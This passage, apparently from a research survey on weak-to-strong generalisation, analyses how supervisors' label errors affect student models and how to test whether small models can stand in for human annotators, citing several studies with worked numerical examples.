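| Its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

The columns are reversed for supervisor 2. The items, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which supervisor will help.

The best mix of the supervisors also depends on the truth. With weights of 5/8 on supervisor 1 and 3/8 on supervisor 2, the student's error is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. Swapping the weights swaps the two errors. An even mix gives 2.25 in both cases. Any mix chosen without knowing the truth has an error at least 0.25 above the best possible in at least one case.

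The supervisors' accuracy differs between these two cases, so measuring it would distinguish them. This example shows that unlabelled data is not enough, and the earlier example with average errors of 5 shows the same for accuracy.

### What a few gold labels add

Only a small part of the missing information requires gold labels. If the supervisor's label for an item is $g$, the trained student's prediction is $s$ and the gold label is $y$, the supervisor's squared error exceeds the student's by

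$$(g-y)^2 - (s-y)^2 = g^2 - s^2 - 2y(g-s)$$

The average of $g^2 - s^2$ can be computed from unlabelled items. Only the average of $y(g-s)$ requires gold labels, and items on which the student and supervisor agree contribute nothing to it. This suggests collecting gold labels on items where the two disagree, although Li and Cai analyse gold labels on randomly drawn items.

The number of gold labels necessary to tell whether the gain is positive grows with the inverse square of its size, so a gain half as large takes four times as many. Choosing how to weight several supervisors can be cheaper than training on the gold labels directly. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ gold labels, the expected excess over the best weighting is at most

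$$\frac{v^2(m-1)}{n}$$

where $v^2$ is an upper limit on the expected square of a label. With five supervisors and 200 gold labels, this is 2% of $v^2$. The number of features the student uses doesn't enter the formula. But a random sample can miss rare kinds of item, and more unlabelled data can't fill that gap.

These results cover only linear students with fixed settings. The theory does not cover choosing a different stopping time for each supervisor, and it generally does not cover fine-tuning a whole language model. All the experiments are synthetic. In one, supervisor accuracy and student value had a rank correlation of 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in every direction, and 0.34 when they had structure. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors show the same difference.

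### Similarity between the supervisor and the student

Goel and colleagues measure how similar the supervisor's mistakes are to those the student already makes, which can be done before training. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), extends error consistency by distinguishing between different wrong answers and using the probabilities that models give to each option.

The observed agreement is the chance that two answers match if we draw one from each model's probabilities:

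$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the two models' probabilities for option $o$ of item $i$. The expected agreement uses $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$, the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, and assumes that the rest is spread evenly over the wrong ones. If every question has $K$ options,

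$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{K-1}$$

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For yes/no items with definite answers, CAPA is the same as error consistency. With more options, the two measures can differ. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions and are both wrong on 15%. Error consistency is 0.29 whichever wrong options they choose. CAPA is 0.38 if their wrong answers always match and 0.06 if they never do.

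For the 12 pairs of supervisor and student described earlier, Goel and colleagues measured CAPA on each of the 15 tasks before the student trained on the supervisor's labels, and then measured how far the student's accuracy rose above its starting point. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
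| Gold-trained student | 86.3% |
| Right wherever the supervisor or the gold-trained student is right | 89.2% |

The last row shows that a gold-trained student isn't a strict ceiling, because the supervisor knows some answers that it doesn't.

Similarity and gain had a correlation of −0.85, so students gained more from supervisors whose mistakes differed more from their own. After adjusting for the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the student, the correlation was −0.35 (p < 0.01). Similarity alone accounts for about 72% of the variance in gain, but only about 12% of the variance that remains after the adjustment.

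The drop probably occurs because a student that starts far behind its supervisor has more to gain and also gives different answers. CAPA may add to this effect, because a student that gives each answer to a yes/no question a 50% probability has a CAPA of 0 with every supervisor. Low similarity may therefore only mean that the student hasn't yet learned the task.

Even the remaining −0.35 doesn't show that dissimilar mistakes cause larger gains, because the tasks differ in many ways besides similarity. On a task with many wrong gold labels, for instance, accurate models appear to share mistakes and have less room for measured improvement. The 180 training runs also reuse the same seven models and 15 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 180 independent runs would. Goel and colleagues say that establishing causation would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less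 capable, which is an open problem. A partial solution is to train one student on one task with several equally accurate supervisors, so that the student's starting point and the accuracy gap stay the same.

### Errors concentrated in a minority group

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors whose errors concentrate in one group of items. A spurious correlation is a pattern that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. Birds with mismatched backgrounds are the minority group and make up 5% of the original training set. A supervisor that relies on the background will make many of its errors in this group.

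Their theory again uses linear models and squared error. Let the minority group's share be $a$ in the supervisor's training data, $b$ in the items the student trains on, and $t$ in the test data. For a student that represents the groups in a completely different way from the supervisor and has plenty of labels, the gain is proportional to

$$k + D\left[(t-a)^2-(b-a)^2\right]$$

where $k$ is the number of group features the supervisor uses and $D$ measures how far apart those features place the groups. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the gain is always positive. If $a$ is 0.4, $b$ is 0.1 and $t$ is 0.5, the gain is negative when $D$ is more than 12.5 times $k$.

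Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on Waterbirds and three other image benchmarks. Adding minority items to the student's data increased the gain when the supervisor had trained on balanced data, but reduced it when the supervisor had trained on the original imbalanced data. In the second case, the student did worse because its data no longer matched the supervisor's training data.

But changing the mix of items also changes the labels' accuracy. A supervisor that errs mostly on minority items gives the student more wrong labels when there are more of those items. In the theory, this accounts for the whole effect of the mismatch on this kind of student, because the student's error equals the supervisor's error on the student's training items, minus a constant that depends on $k$. The result is therefore a strong reason to match supervisors' accuracy on the items the student will train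 on, but it doesn't show that concentrated errors are worse when that accuracy is the same.

Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't require knowing which items belong to the minority. They retrained the student on the items it was most confident about, with a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the labels less heavily. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and group mix. When the supervisor had trained on imbalanced data and the student's items were balanced, the confident items included fewer minority items, which brought the student's mix closer to the supervisor's.

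### Where the theories agree and conflict

The measures differ in when they are available and what they assume:

| Predictor of gain | Available before training the student? | Needs gold labels? | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit | No | Not for misfit itself | Squared error; a convex set of possible students that includes the truth |
| Expansion | Only by training trial students | Yes | The student gives neighbours similar answers; the supervisor is mostly right in each class |
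| Overlap density | Yes | No | Easy and hard patterns are separable; low confidence reveals hard-only items |
| Filtered error | Yes, if the student's features are known | Yes | Squared error; a linear student with fixed settings |
| CAPA | Yes | Yes | The link to gain is a correlation, with no proof behind it |
| Match between group mixes | Yes, if group membership is known | No | Linear models, with simple bell-shaped features |

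In all of these theories, a student gains when it can learn the truth but can't easily reproduce the supervisor's errors. In Charikar and colleagues' theory and in Li and Cai's, this is because the student can't represent the errors, whereas in Lang and colleagues' theory, the student may be able to represent an error but can't copy it without mislabelling neighbouring examples that the supervisor labelled correctly.

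Charikar and colleagues' theorem subtracts the student's disagreement with the labels from the limit on its error, while Lang and colleagues' theorem adds it. The theorems are consistent because Charikar and colleagues assume that the student already fits the labels as well as it can, so any remaining disagreement is error in the labels that it couldn't copy. Lang and colleagues allow the student to fit the labels poorly for any reason, so disagreement can include the student's own mistakes. Making a student disagree more, for example by stopping its training early, helps only if it was copying errors.

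CAPA conflicts more seriously with the idea of inherited error. Suppose a student starts with 80% accuracy and makes random errors. Its CAPA with both R and L is 0, because its errors are independent of theirs. But the idealised student reaches 100% when trained on R and falls to 75% when trained on L. CAPA doesn't reflect this difference because it compares the supervisor's errors with those the student already makes, not with those the student can learn.

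## Compare a human supervisor with a small-model stand-in

An experiment that uses a small model in place of a person is informative about human supervision only if the model's labels affect the student as a person's would. Neither equal accuracy nor any other single measure covered so far guarantees this, but we can use them together to identify a poor stand-in before anyone relies on it.

### The procedure

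1. Give people and the model the same new items and the same instructions. Take the gold labels from another source, such as experts or an automatic check.
2. Have at least three people label every item, ideally 1,000 items or more, and keep each person's labels separate. Train several copies of the model.
3. For each person, pick copies of the model with the same accuracy.
4. Compute the measures for every labeller, with bootstrap intervals.
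5. Check whether the model differs from people more than people differ from one another.
6. Train the same student on each set of labels and on gold labels, with several random seeds.

Step 5 requires deciding in advance how large a difference would matter. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small sample can miss a large one. Suppose a person and a model both resemble H, and the experimenter will accept a gap of up to 0.1 between their values of φ for errors and difficulty. With 2,000 items, the uncertainty in the gap is about ±0.04, so the data can show whether the gap is small enough. With 200 items, it is about ±0.14, so even an observed gap of zero couldn't show that.

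The gold labels can also make a small model's errors differ from a human's for reasons unrelated to ability. Wei and colleagues found CIFAR-100 photographs of a man holding a flatfish that people tend to label "man", although the gold label is "flatfish". A small model trained on gold labels can learn this convention, but people who never saw those labels can't.

### How voting changes the errors

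Many datasets contain only the majority vote of several annotators, which can have a different error structure from any of them. Here is what happens when three supervisors of the same invented type vote, if their errors are independent within each group of items:

| Type | Error rate of one | Error rate of the vote | Where the vote errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 20% | 10.4% | 10.4% everywhere |
| H | 20% | 15.0% | 0.5% of easy items, 29.5% of hard ones |
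| C | 20% | 15.0% | 0.5% of true "yes" items, 29.5% of true "no" items |
| L | 20% | 22.4% | No short prompts, 89.6% of long ones |

A single H is wrong nine times as often on hard items as on easy ones, while the vote of three is wrong 63 times as often. φ barely changes, rising from 0.40 to 0.41, but the logistic slope rises from 2.6 to 4.5. A model matched to this vote would be 85% accurate and almost perfect on easy items, and no individual H is like that. The stand-in should be matched to the labels the real student would receive. If people will label each item once, it should resemble one person.

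Voting can't remove errors that everyone makes. In Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 labels, all three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images, and all three were right on 59.79%. The difference is about 240 images on which all three chose the same wrong label.

### Profiles of the four supervisors

This table collects the results for the invented supervisors, including those for the idealised student, which learns each group's most common label.

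| Measure | R | H | C | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Error variance explained by true class | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Error variance explained within classes | 0% | 16% | 0% | 75% |
| φ between errors and difficulty | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| κ between two of the same type | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| AUROC of the best single flag | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Errors the idealised student repeats | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
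| PGR of the idealised student | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |

H and C tie on accuracy, κ, AUROC and both student measures. Even with few labels, their students would be equally accurate, at about 92% for a student that takes the majority of 11 labels in each group. But H's student would miss hard items, while C's would miss items whose answer is "no". The κ between an H and a C is 0, so C shares no more of H's errors than R does.

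The difference can change an experiment's conclusion. Suppose a researcher is testing a training method that corrects a bias toward "yes". The method could help a student of C a great deal and do nothing for a student of H. If the real annotators resemble H, using C as the stand-in would make the method look much better than it is. Any single score for how well a stand-in matches a human supervisor would have to fix in advance how much a mismatch in class matters compared with a mismatch in difficulty, and that depends on the experiment's purpose.

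### Replacing annotators is a different problem

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test for whether a language model can replace human annotators. The test leaves out one person at a time. It counts how often the model matches the remaining people at least as well as the absent person does, and how often the reverse is true. The model beats that person if its share of items is significantly higher, after an allowance for the model's lower cost. It passes if it beats at least half of the people. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

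That version is meant for a fixed group of annotators. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) handles datasets in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a few human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a set margin. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each.

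Both tests compare the model with individual people, as a stand-in requires, but they accept models that are better than people. Two H supervisors give the same answer on 73% of items, while an H and a flawless labeller agree on 80%. Replacing one H in a panel with a flawless model therefore raises agreement, and the model passes without making any human errors. A stand-in needs an equivalence test, which also rejects a model that agrees with people too well. Omar and colleagues discuss one such test, the Statistical Turing Test, but consider this strictness a drawback for their own purpose.

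*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) asked language models to take a reading test as Norwegian fifth-graders would. It compared their score distributions with real pupils' using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. A separate group of pupils had a divergence of 0.006, which indicates how close a model could reasonably come. Near-random guessing, with 37.8% accuracy, had a divergence of 0.518, and the strongest models diverged even more because they answered nearly everything correctly. Guessing is a poor model of a child, so matching the spread of scores isn't enough without also checking which items each labeller gets wrong.

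### Simulated raters

Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, built stand-ins for human raters and checked them against real labels. They split a dataset in two, trained several neural networks on the gold labels of one half, and had the networks label the other half. The networks differed in design and length of training, among other things. For each network, the researchers recorded "rater features", such as the number of training passes, which represented a rater's experience.

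The check used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 images. People were wrong 4.8% of the time, so the researchers increased the share of wrong human labels to match the simulated raters' error rates. They then measured the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the human and simulated label distributions for each image, and averaged it over the images. At a 13% error rate, the average distance was 0.180 for the simulated raters, 0.196 for class-conditional errors and 0.207 for uniform errors.

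The simulated raters were closest at every noise level, but not by much. If human and simulated errors never fell on the same images, the distance at this error rate would be 0.26, so most of the possible distance remains. Some of that is chance, because each simulated distribution came from only ten labels. Without a comparison between two groups of people, we can't tell how much. The check also combines everything into one average, so it doesn't show whether the simulated raters find the same images hard, share errors as people do, or have the same effect on a student.

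Gu and colleagues compared how simulated raters' errors and random errors affect students. At equal error rates, most training methods did worse with the simulated raters' labels than with randomly wrong ones on two yes/no image tasks, but better on CIFAR-100, where the raters mostly confused similar classes. A stand-in that works on one task therefore needs to be checked again on the next.

Real datasets also mix the work of several people. In *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, Dawson and Polikar (2021) use the term labeller-dependent noise for label errors whose probability depends on the true class, the item and the labeller. They trained a separate network to stand in for each labeller, using a different sample of data for each, then had each network label a different part of the dataset. For handwritten digits, ten networks, each trained on 200 images, mislabelled about 7.6% of items.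 All ten had the same design, so they probably varied less than ten people would.

The mix of labellers can matter as much as their individual profiles. Suppose one L and two R supervisors each label a random third of the items. The overall error rate is still 20%, but the error rate on long prompts falls from L's 80% to 40%. The correct label is the most common one everywhere, so the idealised student scores 100%, compared with 75% when L labels everything. Using one model to stand in for a team of annotators would not capture this effect.

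### Training one student on human and model labels

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, came close to the final step of the procedure. Six crowd workers divided up 3,800 German TikTok comments and marked which were hostile to immigrants. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labelled the same comments. The researchers trained four small language models on each set of labels, with ten random seeds, and tested them on comments labelled by a majority of workers. The scores are macro-F1, an average over the two classes that penalises both missed comments and false alarms:

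| Student | Human labels | GPT-5.2 labels | Qwen3.5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.708 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.724 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.716 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.692 |

For three of the four students, training on GPT-5.2's labels instead of the workers' changed the score by no more than 0.004. But the labels differed sharply on some topics. GPT-5.2 marked 49 percentage points more of the comments about border control as hostile than the workers did. This topic had little effect on the overall score, so the students' scores alone would not have shown the difference.

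The gap between GPT-5.2 and the workers also depended on how the task was worded. The workers answered two questions: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it was negative. When GPT-5.2 answered a single combined question instead, it marked comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile 29 percentage points more often than the workers did. When it answered the workers' two questions, the gap was under one point.

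Hakimi and colleagues also report that students trained on language models' labels were more confident when wrong than students trained on human labels. With human labels, 2–14% of errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 11–30% for GPT-5.2 and 21–39% for Qwen3.5. However, the students trained on model labels had 24,774 of them, while those trained on human labels had 3,800, so the extra data may explain some of the confidence. The test labels also came from the same six workers as the human training labels, which may favour students trained on those workers' labels.

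Two other studies suggest what to record at this step. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025) found that students trained on a language model's labels varied more between runs than students trained on gold labels, so a single run per label set could mislead. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) examined the errors of a student trained to find names in text. The labelling model had also made an error in 81% of the cases where the student marked only part of a name, and in 55% of the cases where the student assigned the wrong type of name. These shares include mistakes a gold-trained student would make anyway, but they are a reason to measure copying separately for each kind of error.

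### Synthetic labels that match a human profile

If no model resembles the annotators, an experimenter can start from gold labels and add errors that do:

1. Divide the items by true class, difficulty and any other feature that predicts the person's errors.
2. Estimate the person's error rate in each group, and how often each wrong answer occurs.
3. In each group of new items, replace gold labels with wrong ones at those rates.

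To imitate several people, the labels also need the right overlap. Klein and colleagues turn their reading of κ as a copying probability into a recipe, in which one simulated labeller copies a set share of the other's outcomes. Two H supervisors already have a κ of 0.16, and copying a share $c$ of outcomes within each difficulty band raises it to

$$\kappa = 0.16 + 0.84c$$

so a κ of 0.5 requires copying about 40% of the outcomes.

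Matching can reproduce only the patterns someone measured. A person could have the same error rates as H in every group but get hard items wrong only when a particular phrase misleads them. Suppose the phrase appears in 400 of the 1,000 hard items, and the person gets 360 of those wrong. Synthetic labels based on H's profile would spread the 360 errors over all the hard items, and the idealised student would score 100%. If that student can recognise the phrase, it would learn the wrong answer to all 400 items from the person's real labels and score 80%. The PGR would be 1 with the synthetic labels and 0 with the real ones.

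Adding more summary statistics won't close this gap in general, as Li and Cai proved for the overlap between supervisors' errors. The practical check is to train the student once on a sample of the person's real labels and once on synthetic labels for the same items. If the results differ, the profile is missing something that affects that student's results.

Another approach is to train a model on the person's own answers. *StudentSim* (2026) does this for learners in education, and scores each simulator on held-out answers from the same learner. For label noise, such a simulator should sample its answers from its predicted probabilities. A perfect simulator of H that always gave the most probable answer would make no errors, because H is right more often than wrong on every kind of item.

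### Will students copy human errors more easily?

Burns and colleagues explain why a small model could mislead even if its errors resembled a person's. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human data as current models do. When trained on human labels, such a model might predict what a person would answer, mistakes included, and perform at a human level even if it could do better. Current students don't get comparable practice at imitating small models, so experiments with small supervisors may overstate how much students will gain from human ones. When Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by putting the weak supervisor's answer in the prompt, the PGR fell almost to zero.

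The argument depends on student models being able to predict human errors, and the evidence for that is mixed so far. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models with real students on 3,202 four-option exam questions. For models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the probabilities they gave to the wrong options correlated at 0.28 to 0.37 with how often students chose them. When models answered incorrectly, they picked the students' most common wrong answer about 49–59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random wrong option. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, reached 52%, so size made little difference.

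These models weren't trained to predict students' mistakes, and such training can help. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) generated examples of faulty reasoning and trained models on them, which made the models better at simulating the wrong answer that a given misconception would produce. The failure of large models to pass as fifth-graders is also weak evidence against the argument, because a model that can't imitate a child from a one-line prompt may still learn to do so from thousands of the child's labels.

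The argument also requires that training on human labels makes the student use this ability. Wei and colleagues found that an image network memorised wrong human labels more readily than artificial ones with the same confusion matrix. But that result concerns training images, not new ones, and the network had not learned from human text. Kohli's panel of language models shared more errors with one another than people did, so a student might instead copy another model's mistakes more easily than a person's.

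An experimenter could test the argument directly by measuring excess agreement, which is how much more often a student agrees with its supervisor's errors than a gold-trained student does. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether results look similar when third-graders supervise the strongest current models. The experimenter could train students of several sizes on the children's labels, and others on labels from a small model with the same accuracy and profile. Each size needs its own gold-trained student for comparison. If Burns and colleagues are right, excess agreement should be higher for the children's errors than for the small model's, and the difference should grow with the size of the student. With 400 errors from each supervisor and a margin of about 5 points on each estimate, a difference of less than 7 points could be chance.
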